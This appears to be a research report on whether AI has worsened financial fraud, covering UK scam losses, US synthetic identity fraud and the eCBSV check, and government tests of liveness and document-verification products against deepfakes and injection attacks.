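### Failed investment, or investment in the wrong place?

Frontier Economics, which dated each scam by when the victim paid rather than when the bank confirmed the fraud, found that scam losses fell for a time. Monthly losses through Faster Payments were about 21 per cent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. Losses per £1 million sent also fell, from £181 to £116, which suggests that the controls firms had added since 2023 were working.

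The comparison may overstate the improvement because it counts only scams reported within six months, so it misses many investment scams, the largest source of losses. A company that handles victims' claims found that many investment cases take 18 months or longer to surface. The improvement may also have been temporary. By June 2025 the number of scam payments had passed its 2023 peak, mainly because of low-value purchase scams. Faster Payments claims for everything except investment scams were 21 per cent higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier.

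Investment has therefore had some effect on persuasion scams, but most of it is spent at the moment of payment, when the customer is already convinced and the bank knows least. Criminals also need an advert or profile to find the victim and an account to receive the money, and a bank or platform could inspect these without judging the customer's reasons for paying. Banks don't control the adverts, and the duties of online platforms are a separate dispute, but banks do control the accounts that every scam needs.

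Spending on this point and its results both look small. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, which saved £4.9 million, less than 1 per cent of APP losses. Receiving firms returned only 16 per cent of the value of scam claims in the first year of the new rules. One small firm complained to Frontier Economics that suspected fraudsters it blocks can open accounts elsewhere.

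These weak results suggest why no single bank has made a bigger effort, though they don't prove that one would succeed. A data-sharing scheme is worth little until most firms join, small firms doubt that it would repay the cost, and attempts to make sharing compulsory have stalled. A bank with money to spend may therefore get a better return from reviewing more of its own alerts, even though most are false alarms.

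## Has AI made synthetic identity fraud worse, and have lenders paid to stop it?

A synthetic identity should be easier to catch than a persuasion scam, because the customer doesn't exist and a single fact would show it. In a scam, the bank is dealing with a real customer whose reasons it can't check. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where lenders identify borrowers by their Social Security number, which the government issues to track people's earnings and benefits.

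### How an invented person gets credit

A typical synthetic identity combines a real Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth. When a criminal applies for credit in that name, the lender checks with a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowing records. The bureau has no record of the applicant, so the lender will probably refuse, but the enquiry can prompt the bureau to open a file. Eventually some lender offers a card with a low limit.

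GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the criminal then pays the card bill on time, builds a good credit history and gradually gets a higher limit. After that, the criminal runs up a large debt and stops paying, which bankers call busting out, and the lender has to look for a borrower who never existed.

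Synthetic identity fraud can run for months or years, according to FICO's *Understanding Synthetic Identity Fraud and How to Prevent It*, because there is no account owner to notice it. A thief with a stolen card has to act before the owner does. The real holder of the Social Security number used in a synthetic identity may be a child who won't apply for credit for a decade. The lender has no reason to complain either, because the invented person is a good customer until the last few weeks.

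### What AI speeds up

*What Is Real?*, an article from the Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement programme, describes the steps of synthetic identity fraud that generative AI makes easier. AI tools can turn leaked personal data into a plausible profile, forge matching utility bills and identity documents, apply to many lenders at once and attempt the face checks. After the accounts open, software can make ordinary-looking purchases and adjust them when one sets off an alert. TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells fraud detection, claims in its *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) that one person can now run a loan fraud that used to take ten, but it offers the figure as an illustration and did not measure it.

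AI can't shorten the time it takes to build a synthetic identity's credit history, because the history is a record of months of payments and lenders raise limits only after they have seen some. The criminal also has to make those payments with real money. Suppose one person can manage 20 identities for 18 months each, and software raises that to 200. Ten times as many identities would default, but no sooner. Identities that criminals began to build in 2023, when generative AI was new, would mostly default between 2024 and 2026, and the credit available to them would rise before the losses did.

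Criminals who steal a real person's identity also get that person's credit history, so they can profit sooner than those who use synthetic identities. Forged documents help both groups. According to SentiLink's *What happened to identity fraud rates in 2H 2025*, 5.61 per cent of the account applications that the fraud-detection firm analysed were identity theft and only 0.58 per cent were synthetic.

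### Loss estimates from $182 million to $20 billion

Estimates of what synthetic identities cost differ by a factor of more than 100, and GAO cites both the lowest and the highest. In 2021, US financial institutions sent the Treasury about 3,000 reports covering $182 million in suspicious activity involving synthetic identities. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston put losses at $6 billion for 2016 and later cited a study that put them at $20 billion for 2020.

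Two commercial estimates fall in between. *The Synthetic Identity Crisis*, a report by the research firm Datos Insights with Mitek, which sells identity checks, estimates losses of about $2.94 billion in 2025. TransUnion measures lenders' exposure, the credit that synthetic identities could draw on.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the US Treasury, 2021 | $182m | Suspected cases that institutions recognised as synthetic |
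| TransUnion, end of 2025 | $2.6bn | Credit available to synthetic identities on car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans |
| Datos Insights, 2025 | $2.94bn | Losses on US unsecured credit |
| Boston Fed, 2016 | $6bn | Losses from synthetic identity fraud |
| Study cited by the Boston Fed, 2020 | $20bn | Losses from synthetic identity fraud |

Datos puts unsecured losses in 2020 at $1.8 billion, less than a tenth of the $20 billion estimate for that year. Part of the gap is due to definitions. According to FinTech Global's *Synthetic identity fraud now a systemic threat in 2026* (2026), the Datos figure leaves out the later frauds that synthetic identities make possible through deposit accounts, cheques and money mules. But those frauds would have to total about $18 billion a year to close the gap, and no published count comes near that.

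TransUnion measures exposure and Datos measures losses, so an identity with a $10,000 limit and no debt adds $10,000 to TransUnion's total and nothing to Datos's. An identity that busts out presumably drops out of TransUnion's total once the lender closes the account. TransUnion (2025) announced a record exposure of $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, but the newer report gives $3.1 billion for the same date, followed by a fall.

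| End of year | Lenders' exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.0bn | |
| 2022 | $2.7bn | +35% |
| 2023 | $3.0bn | +11% |
| 2024 | $3.1bn | +3% |
| 2025 | $2.6bn | −16% |

Nearly all of the first jump came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and three years after the release exposure was slightly lower. Exposure should rise before losses do, so this is the best evidence that AI has not yet caused a surge of synthetic borrowers in American lending.

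The evidence is far from conclusive. TransUnion's formula is proprietary, and the company can count only the synthetic identities it recognises. If AI makes them more convincing, the total could fall while the problem grows. The figures also change after publication. Digital Transactions' *Synthetic Identity Tops the Hit Parade of Tactics To Commit Digital Fraud* reported TransUnion's total for 2023 as $3.1 billion, and it is now $3.0 billion.

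TransUnion suggests that criminals may be taking synthetic identities to less prepared industries, such as education, healthcare and telecoms. In 2025 its telecoms clients suspected fraud in 35 per cent of attempts from the US to open accounts, compared with 3.8 per cent across all industries. These rates cover every kind of fraud and depend on how strict each client is, so they only weakly support this suggestion.

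### Ten per cent a year or sixteen?

The rise from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025 is about 10 per cent a year. Yet coverage of the same research puts the growth of synthetic identity fraud at about 16 per cent a year, which would have taken losses to $3.8 billion by 2025. CFO Dive also reports the research's projection of just over $3.1 billion for 2026, only about 5 per cent more than in 2025.

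The two rates could both be right if the 16 per cent refers to the number of attacks. In that case, the average loss per attack has fallen by about 5 per cent a year. If the 16 per cent refers to losses, it contradicts the dollar figures.

Lending grew too, with Americans' credit card debt rising from roughly $0.8 trillion at the end of 2020 to more than $1.2 trillion five years later, or about 9 per cent a year. As a share of card debt, the losses Datos reports barely changed, going from about 22 cents per $100 to about 24 cents. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the losses include personal loans and because households had paid down their cards during the pandemic, which makes the growth in lending since then look faster than usual. Still, losses have roughly kept pace with lending, so AI doesn't seem to have transformed synthetic identity fraud.

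Two other figures are weak evidence that AI has made things much worse for American lenders. In the Datos research, 40 per cent of institutions had already seen more attacks linked to AI. Datos surveyed 114 fraud executives across several continents, according to the press release carried by NoCash, so the figure reflects their impressions and doesn't measure American losses. FedPayments Improvement reports an eightfold global rise in synthetic identity fraud in 2025, but Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8x in 2025* attributes much of that growth to Latin America, where regulated online gambling has expanded.

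SentiLink's more recent *What 170M applications tell us about fraud in 2026* (2026) reports that the rates of synthetic applications and identity theft both fell over the first half of 2026, although identity theft for the half-year as a whole was still the highest the firm had recorded. These are rates of attempts. Like TransUnion and Mitek, SentiLink sells detection, so it has a reason to make the problem look large, which makes its report of a decline more believable.

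### Losses that look like bad debt

When a borrower stops paying, the lender eventually writes off the debt. A synthetic borrower who disappears looks much like a real one who has lost a job. Nobody reports that the account isn't theirs, so the lender would have to investigate after the money is gone to learn that the borrower never existed. Mitek's *What is synthetic identity fraud* says investigators who review written-off loans are sometimes surprised to find invented people among them. For this reason, GAO believes the $182 million reported in 2021 is probably too low.

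In *Synthetic 2.0*, a study for the research firm Javelin, Olson (2026) adds that the industry has no standard way to classify these cases and that most institutions are more exposed than they realise. Two lenders with identical losses could therefore report very different amounts of fraud, and the one that investigates more carefully would look worse.

Misclassifying fraud losses can also distort budgets. Under Gordon and Loeb's formula, a firm that is certain to lose $400,000 without protection should spend $100,000 on it. If the firm records three quarters of that loss as bad debt and counts only $100,000 as fraud, the same formula gives an optimal spending level of zero.

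Criminals can make the records worse through credit washing. After busting out an identity, they dispute the unpaid debt, claiming that it resulted from identity theft. If the dispute succeeds, credit-scoring models ignore the debt and the criminals can use the identity again. According to TransUnion, write-offs that consumers had removed from their credit reports in this way rose from $923 million at the end of 2024 to $2.2 billion a year later. Some of those people must be genuine victims, and the share of credit disputes that alleged fraud stayed at 13 per cent, so the rise shows only how much credit washing there might be.

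### Checking the number against government records

The most direct defence is to check with the government that the applicant exists. A 2018 law required the Social Security Administration (SSA) to let lenders do this electronically, and the service, eCBSV, opened to a pilot group in June 2020. With the applicant's consent, a lender submits a name, date of birth and Social Security number. The system immediately reports whether all three match SSA's records and whether the number's holder has died.

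This check should catch an invented name attached to a real number, but a thief who has someone's real name, number and date of birth will pass it. The Social Security Administration warns in its *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* that a match doesn't prove the applicant is the person named.

Lenders have used eCBSV much less than SSA planned. SSA expected 123 direct users to make 1.1 billion checks in the 2021 financial year, but by 2023 there were 25 direct users and 76.8 million checks a year. Most direct users were credit bureaus and service providers, which made checks for about 946 financial institutions. The United States has roughly 9,000 banks and credit unions, plus other lenders. Checks fell to 58 million in the 2024 financial year. SentiLink alone analysed more than 236 million applications in half of 2025, so eCBSV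 can reach only a small part of the market.

GAO interviewed 16 firms that had used eCBSV or considered it, and all but one complained about the fees. By law, users must repay everything SSA spends on the service. To recover its costs by 2027, SSA needed to collect about $13.6 million a year, which would have been about 1 cent per check at the volume it first forecast but was about 18 cents at the actual volume. A lender making 7 million checks a year would have paid $276,500 under the 2019 prices and $4.5 million under the 2023 prices. Of the nine direct users due to renew after that increase, three cancelled and three bought fewer checks. One of the three that cancelled had already signed up again through another legal entity to keep the old price.

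An industry group told Federal News Network that the short deadline for recovering the service's cost risked "a vicious cycle" of fewer users and higher fees. The Social Security Administration's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025) later cut the price of 7 million checks to $3.2 million, or 46 cents each, and put the cost of running the whole service at about $4 million a year. If the service prevented 1 per cent of the losses that Datos estimates, it would save about $29 million a year.

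Price alone can't explain the low take-up. At SentiLink's rate, about one application in 172 is synthetic, so at 46 cents a check a lender pays $79 for each synthetic applicant. If its other controls already catch nine in ten, finding each additional one costs $790. An undetected synthetic borrower with a $5,000 credit limit would cost the lender far more.

The false alarms may cost more than the fees. A "no" can result from a typing error, a married name or a nickname, and ten of the 16 firms told GAO that this limited the value of the answer. If 3 per cent of honest applicants got a "no", the lender would flag about five honest people for every synthetic identity, and each of those five would need a phone call or might take their business elsewhere. One firm limited its use of eCBSV for fear of refusing real customers. Eight firms also complained about the consent rules, partly because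 the extra steps lead some applicants to give up.

SSA at first refused to say which detail had failed to match, because criminals could use the answer to correct their guesses. It now tells the lender, which may not pass this on to the applicant. This should help staff tell an applicant with a new surname from an invented person. In January 2026 SSA gave GAO a plan to open eCBSV to organisations outside finance by June, though SSA's web page *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* still limits it to financial institutions and their agents.

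### Bureau models, document checks and monitoring

One firm told GAO that other ways to confirm an applicant's details, such as credit reports, cost about half as much. Credit reports are a poor substitute for detecting synthetic identities because credit bureau records include details that people gave when they applied for credit. A criminal who has spent a year building a credit file under a false identity has also created the records that confirm it.

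Credit bureaus can do better by looking for patterns across lenders, such as several names that share one Social Security number, or a cluster of new borrowers at one address. No single lender sees enough applications to do this. McConvey (2026), in *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*, reports that TransUnion launched new scores for synthetic identities and credit washing in October 2026. The scores are also meant to help lenders explain refusals, which US law requires when a credit report contributes to the decision, even if the lender suspects the applicant doesn't exist.

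Document checks look for signs that AI made an image, such as odd pixel patterns or traces that software leaves in the file. Face checks similarly try to catch deepfakes. Both checks happen when someone opens an account, and criminals can keep trying other lenders until one accepts them.

Once a synthetic identity has opened an account, monitoring is the only defence left, but it seems to get less attention than checks on new accounts. Datos Insights' *AI-Powered Synthetic Identity Attacks Pose a Novel Risk to Financial Institutions* reports that 83 per cent of banks plan to strengthen controls on new accounts, while 36 per cent focus on detecting threats already inside. That balance may be sensible, since an invented borrower who pays every bill gives the bank little to detect. Lenders could still rerun the Social Security check before raising a credit limit, when a wrong decision costs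 the most.

### Do lenders that adopt these defences lose less?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of losses at lenders that use eCBSV and lenders that don't. GAO suggested that SSA could track the rate of synthetic identity fraud that financial institutions report. But the targets SSA adopted in December 2025 cover things like uptime, response times, cost and the number of checks, and none measures fraud.

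SSA had 124 applicants for the pilot and limited the first stage to ten users. If it had chosen the ten by lottery and collected loss figures from all the applicants, the difference between the two groups would have shown how the check affected losses. SSA could still run a similar test if it opens eCBSV to new industries in stages.

Better defences could explain the falls in TransUnion's exposure and SentiLink's application rates, but neither firm separates lenders that invested in them from those that did not. Tighter lending would also reduce the credit available to synthetic identities and the reward for creating them.

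### Underinvestment, poor measurement or a missing shared control

Some of the evidence is consistent with underinvestment. A useful check has been on sale since 2020, its price looks modest beside the likely losses, and most lenders have not bought it. In a June 2026 survey for TransUnion's *Fraud in the Age of Continuous Trust* (2026), 53 per cent of business leaders said synthetic identity fraud was the threat their organisations were least prepared to manage. But the lenders that have not bought the check may already catch the same applicants in other ways. One told GAO that the added value did not justify the cost, and without loss figures nobody can say whether it was right.

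Poor measurement is a more basic problem than underinvestment, because a lender that records synthetic identity losses as bad debt can't know how much a defence would save. It also makes it almost impossible to test whether investment decides the outcome of this kind of fraud, since a lender that starts looking for synthetic identities will at first report more fraud just as its spending rises.

Unlike investment scams, synthetic identity fraud has a shared control, and any lender can buy a check. Participation by other lenders would lower the price and improve the bureaus' records, but no lender can buy that. The lender that issues the first card, perhaps with a $300 limit, is best placed to stop a synthetic identity early but has the least to lose. Each refusal it makes mostly protects the lenders that would have offered $10,000 later, and they don't pay it to do so.

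The loss figures also count against the decisive version of the claim, that AI raises losses wherever defenders fail to invest enough. If lenders have underinvested, cheap forgeries should have caused losses to rise sharply by now. But Datos's figures show losses growing about as fast as lending, and TransUnion's exposure figure has fallen. Either lenders' ordinary controls are better than their low use of eCBSV suggests, or the time it takes to build a credit history still limits criminals more than the price of a forged document does.

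## Can liveness checks keep up with deepfakes?

Anyone who applies for credit remotely usually has to pass three automated checks. Software judges whether a photo of an identity document is genuine, compares the applicant's selfie with the picture on the document, and runs liveness detection on the selfie. AI-generated faces threaten the liveness check most directly.

Liveness detection matters most when the criminal is posing as somebody else. Without it, the criminal could hold a copy of the victim's photo up to the camera, and the photo would match the victim's passport. The check can't stop a criminal who puts their own picture on a forged document, because they are a real person and their face matches the picture, so only the document check can catch them.

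### Passive and active checks

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types of liveness check by what the user has to do. A passive check analyses a picture or video that the phone has already taken, looking for flaws such as unnatural skin texture or a seam around the face. An active check asks the user to do something in real time, such as blink or turn their head. Passive checks are quicker and annoy customers less, but buyers have often considered them weaker.

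### From photos and masks to injected video

In a presentation attack, the criminal shows the camera a fake. Testers working for the US government sort these attacks into three classes, according to Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part in the tests. Class A covers cheap fakes such as printouts and pictures on a screen. Class B covers masks and cut-out photos, and Class C covers attacks that need specialised hardware or expensive materials.

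In an injection attack, the criminal feeds false video into the system in place of the camera's picture. Injection suits deepfakes because there is no paper, screen or mask for the software to detect. iProov (2026), which sells face checks, points out that criminals can also automate injection and run thousands of attempts at once, whereas a presentation attack needs somebody physically present. The company reports that injection attacks on iPhones and iPads grew by 740 per cent in 2025, but that is its own count.

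Active checks used to have a clear advantage against recorded video because the criminal couldn't know in advance which movement the software would ask for. Real-time deepfakes remove that advantage by copying the movements of the person operating them. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) assumes that such a deepfake can reproduce any facial movement a bank requests. Asking a customer to turn their head is now useful mainly if the movement makes the fake look worse.

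### Standards for testing the checks

Laboratories that test against ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for presentation attacks, report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks wrongly accepted, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users wrongly rejected. Neither rate means much alone, since a check that rejected everyone would have an APCER of zero.

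That standard doesn't cover injection. Europe filled the gap with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, first issued in November 2024. The specification includes tests with genuine users but leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard, so a vendor has to pass both to show its product handles both kinds of attack (iTeh Standards, *Biometric data injection attack detection*). Another European standard, ETSI TS 119 461, now requires independent injection tests for some identity checks (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026, *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*).

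In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets requirements for organisations that check identities. The latest version of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) added requirements on injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. An earlier draft would have required liveness checks to accept fewer than 15 per cent of impostor attacks. FaceTec, a vendor, objected that the draft didn't also require compliance with a testing standard such as ISO/IEC 30107-3.

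Testing has lagged well behind the attacks. NIST (2023) compared only passive software working on ordinary images. ID R&D, a vendor that did well in that comparison, notes that it left out injected images. The comparison is now useful mainly as history. The American laboratory iBeta, which certifies many liveness products, began offering injection tests only in June 2026 (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026). The ISO version of the European specification is due in 2027. In July 2026 experts were still discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every test should include (Biometric Update, *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*).

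### The 2024 government test

The best public evidence on presentation attacks comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tests commercial products at a facility in Maryland. DHS gives each product a code name, so the public learns which vendor made it only if the vendor discloses it.

For the 2024 round, DHS selected six active and 15 passive products that it considered broadly representative of the state of the art. About 660 volunteers took part, and testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks. The volunteers used the active products on phones, while the passive products analysed images the testers had already collected. DHS wanted each product to accept fewer than 3 per cent of attacks and reject fewer than 3 per cent of genuine users.

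Two active and two passive products stopped every attack, but others failed badly. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one product had an error rate of 88 per cent against printouts and screens, the simplest fakes, although the median was 2 per cent.

The active products' security came with wrongful rejections of honest users. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* gives rates from 3.5 to 58.6 per cent, so no active product met the target. Active products made errors for 20 per cent of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9 per cent of younger adults. Passive products rejected fewer honest users. Nine of the 15 met the target, and the median product rejected none.

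### The 2025 government test

DHS ran a second round with 645 volunteers in 2025 and published the results in 2026. Testers tried all three classes of attack on 18 products.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Active products tested | 6 | 6 |
| Active products that stopped every attack | 2 | 1 |
| Passive products tested | 15 | 12 |
| Passive products that stopped every attack | 2 | 0 |
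| Limit for rejecting genuine users | 3% | 5% |
| Active products within that limit | 0 | 2 |
| Passive products within that limit | 9 | 8 |

Only one of the 12 passive products, Paravision's, met the security threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. It accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks, rejected at most 0.5 per cent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Paravision says the next-best passive product's error rate was eight times higher, which would be about 14 per cent.

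Identy.io's active product was the only one of the 18 to accept no attacks. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that it wrongly rejected 6 per cent of genuine users, which is its rate on iPhones. The company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), gives 3.4 per cent on Android phones. The only active product to meet every threshold, from Idemia Public Security, accepted 3.3 per cent of attacks and rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine users.

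These results don't show that gestures beat passive analysis. Identy.io competed in the active group, but says its product asks for no gestures. Vendors in that group also controlled how the picture was taken, because testers assessed their whole process, while passive products again had to work on images taken by someone else's software. Controlling the capture may help a vendor more than asking customers to turn their heads.

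Expensive attacks were not always the hardest to stop. Aware reported that its passive liveness product blocked every attack in the expensive Class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. The product still missed the security threshold, so it must have accepted too many of the cheaper fakes.

Products that led one round did not necessarily lead the next. Idemia's liveness detection stopped every attack in 2024 but let some through in 2025. The testers may have used better fakes, the company may have entered a different version, or it may have loosened its settings to reject fewer honest users. For the same reasons, the fall in the number of perfect passive products from two to none doesn't prove that attackers are gaining.

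### Dim light and different phones

Even the 2025 passive test may overstate how well products work. Howard and colleagues, who included members of the government's test team, measured how often nine passive products from nine vendors rejected genuine users in realistic conditions. They photographed 634 volunteers in September 2024 on three models of phone. Each vendor had set its product to reject 1 per cent of genuine users. The table shows how many products rejected fewer than 3 per cent on all three phones, and the average rejection rate.

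| How the volunteers took the picture | Products below 3% on every phone | Average share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff help | 7 of 9 | 4% |
| Office light, automatic selfie | 4 of 9 | 8% |
| Dim light, with staff help | 1 of 9 | 14% |

One product rejected no genuine users in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66 per cent of them on an iPhone 14 and 4 per cent on a Samsung Galaxy S22. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor. Customers were already using eight of the nine products.

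The study included no attacks, but its results matter for security. Nearly everyone who takes a selfie for a bank is honest, so a bank whose check rejects too many customers will be tempted to loosen it. Howard and colleagues warn that the looser check will catch fewer attacks, even in good light.

The problem gets worse when a bank combines checks. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of liveness, face matching and document products. The median combination accepted only 46 per cent of genuine users, and fewer than 1 per cent of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. Three checks that each accepted 77 per cent of genuine users would together accept 46 per cent if their errors were unrelated, so combining tolerable products can produce an unusable system. SAIC sells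 testing, but the figures come from DHS's evaluation.

### Why vendors can report zero successful attacks

Many vendors advertise much better results than these. iProov (2025), for example, reports a 0 per cent attack success rate in iBeta's tests at Levels 1 and 2. A confirmation letter from iBeta (2024) shows how such a figure is produced. Under contract, iBeta attacked a passive product from the vendor Veridas with five types of fake, using each type 150 times on each of two phones, and all 1,500 attacks failed.

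That is a good result. If the 1,500 attempts were a random sample of what criminals do, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.2 per cent. But the sample contained only five kinds of fake, at the second of three levels of difficulty, and the testers had up to 24 hours for each kind. Criminals can spend longer and try other methods. The certificate covers only one version of the software on two phones, so it can't show how the next version will behave on a cheaper phone.

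The rejection rate is the other half of the explanation. iBeta measured how often Veridas's product rejected genuine users but put the figure in a separate report, so a reader of the letter can't tell whether the product turned away one honest customer in a hundred or one in five while stopping every fake. DHS limits both how often a product accepts fakes and how often it rejects genuine users. Identy.io's face technology made neither error in iBeta's Level 1 and 2 tests, but rejected between 3.4 and 6 per cent of genuine users in the government test. It still accepted no attacks, so its certificate was a good guide to its security but a poor one to the inconvenience for customers.

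Passive products may also do better in a laboratory because they take their own pictures there. The Veridas test included the vendor's selfie software, which can require a clear, well-positioned face. In the government's passive tests, products had to use the pictures supplied to them.

Finally, vendors publicise the tests they pass, while DHS publishes results for every product it tests. A buyer who sees only certificates will therefore think the market is better than it is.

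### Document checks

A criminal who puts their own picture on a forged document can pass liveness detection and face matching, so catching the fraud depends on the document check. In 2024, DHS tested 12 document-checking products with 1,000 genuine American identity cards and 1,000 fakes. According to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*, DHS withheld the error rates to avoid helping fraudsters, but Arun Vemury, who directed the work, said they "were quite large".

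Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven products accepted too many forgeries in 2025. The best, from Microblink, accepted 0.88 per cent of forgeries and rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine documents. Incode's product rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of forgeries. A third product rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and accepted more than 10 per cent of forgeries, so a forged card had a better chance of passing than a real one. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that nearly half the products did no better than chance.

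Face matching performed better. Ten of 16 products met all the 2025 thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But the median product's error rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim, and only seven products handled such impostors acceptably.

Some passports and identity cards let banks avoid this problem because they contain a chip with the owner's photo and details, digitally signed by the issuing government. A phone can read the chip, and the bank can verify the signature instead of judging how the card looks. Confirmation of payee similarly gives banks a fact to check before a payment. The chip helps only customers who have such a document and a phone that can read it.

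### Gestures, virtual cameras and motion sensors

Researchers are looking for signals that injected deepfakes don't reproduce well. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether random gestures expose real-time face swaps. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which software replaced their face with somebody else's and injected the result. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then made at least five gestures.

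The study used a detector that had not been trained on either of the two face-swapping programs. Its AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 over the gestures. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

Part of that gain may come from having more video to analyse, because no single type of gesture was clearly better than holding still. Covering part of the face was worse, lowering the score against one of the programs from 0.910 to 0.840, possibly because its developers had already dealt with that weakness. A gesture that exposes fakes now may therefore make later ones harder to detect.

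The complete system accepted 2.8 per cent of attacks and rejected 11.1 per cent of genuine sessions. These rates are rough because they represent only two attacks and four genuine sessions. The attackers also took about a second longer to complete each gesture. That delay helps identify them for now, but it should shrink as computers get faster.

Another approach ignores the picture and checks whether it comes from a physical camera or from software imitating one. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, trained and tested models on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The models scored above 0.9 on the same AUC measure, but their performance in practice would depend heavily on the setting a bank needs.

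| Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

A bank could not use the two stricter settings, because it would lose most of its customers. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest using a looser setting and combining the check with others. If two checks each let through 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would let through 1 per cent. But a criminal skilled enough to beat one may also beat the other. The researchers' models improved with more training data, which favours large vendors that see many attacks.

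Rantahalvari and colleagues tested a third signal, the movement of the phone, which shakes slightly in a hand but not on a stand. In recordings from 30 people using one model of phone, one method rejected no genuine users but accepted 43.8 per cent of the attacks. Another rejected 2.4 per cent of genuine users and accepted 32.0 per cent of the attacks. Both caught every attack in which the phone was lying still. However, the attacks were simple imitations that involved no real injection, and a criminal who held the phone normally while replacing its video would produce ordinary movement.

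Amada and colleagues compare each moment of the live video with the document's registered photo to find small changes in the face's apparent identity. Their detector beat an earlier method by 21.5 percentage points on deepfakes from collections not used to train it. This is encouraging because banks are most likely to miss unfamiliar fakes.

### What the spread between products means

Good defences against presentation attacks clearly exist, but a bank's results depend heavily on which one it buys. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 applications are presentation attacks like those in the 2025 test.

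| Product | Attacks accepted | Honest applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 17 | about 500 |
| Idemia (active) | 33 | about 4,800 |
| Identy.io (active) | 0 | about 5,900 |

The government's headline rates seem to be each product's worst result across phones, so these figures probably overstate the errors. With the next-best passive product, the bank would accept about 140 attacks. Identy.io's product would stop 17 more attacks than Paravision's, but it would reject about 320 more honest applicants for each additional attack stopped. That tradeoff would be bad for a bank selling small loans but might be good for a firm that moves large sums for each customer.

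Nobody has shown that better liveness products cost more. The published results don't list prices alongside error rates, so a bank can't assume that a more expensive product is safer. This weakens the claim that defender investment explains the outcome of fraud, at least if investment means the size of the budget. Two banks could spend the same on liveness detection and get very different results because one chose a better product. Choosing well does require another kind of investment, in staff who can interpret test results and run a trial on the bank's own customers and phones.

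Banks also need to keep investing after they buy a liveness check. Criminals can download new face-swapping tools as soon as they appear, and passive detectors are often poor at recognising fakes made with tools their developers have not seen. Two banks with the same product could therefore get different results if one installs updates in a week and the other in a year. No public figures seem to show how quickly banks update these systems.

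It is much less certain whether liveness checks are keeping up with injected deepfakes. Some products have passed laboratory tests against the European specification, and Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* describes one that passed at Level 2 (High). But nobody has published a comparison of many products under the same injection attacks, with failures included. The government results from presentation attacks suggest that such a comparison would reveal wide differences between products.

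Protecting the camera's connection to the bank is probably the most promising approach, because every injection attack has to break that connection, however good the fake. Detecting each new generation of deepfakes is an endless task. Vendors that control how the phone takes the picture are better placed to protect the connection than those that only analyse the picture.

The 2025 liveness test identified its 18 products by code name, and by spring 2026 four firms had publicly claimed only five of them. A bank can already narrow its choice by asking each vendor whether it took part and under which code name, and by being wary of any that won't answer.

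## Do institutions that invest more lose less, or does the fraud move elsewhere?

Banks differ in much more than their choice of liveness check. Their fraud teams range from one or two people to hundreds. Some have records of millions of past frauds, and some have customers whom criminals rarely target. To test whether investment decides who loses money, we have to compare banks that invest different amounts and account for their other differences.

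### Large banks, small banks and the data between them

The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on interviews about AI that American officials held in late 2023 with 42 banks, technology suppliers and other organisations. One large firm had about 400 employees working on AI systems to prevent fraud. Another estimated that models trained only on its own records had cut fraud by 50 per cent. Smaller firms said they lacked the staff and expertise to build such systems, so they relied entirely on outside suppliers.

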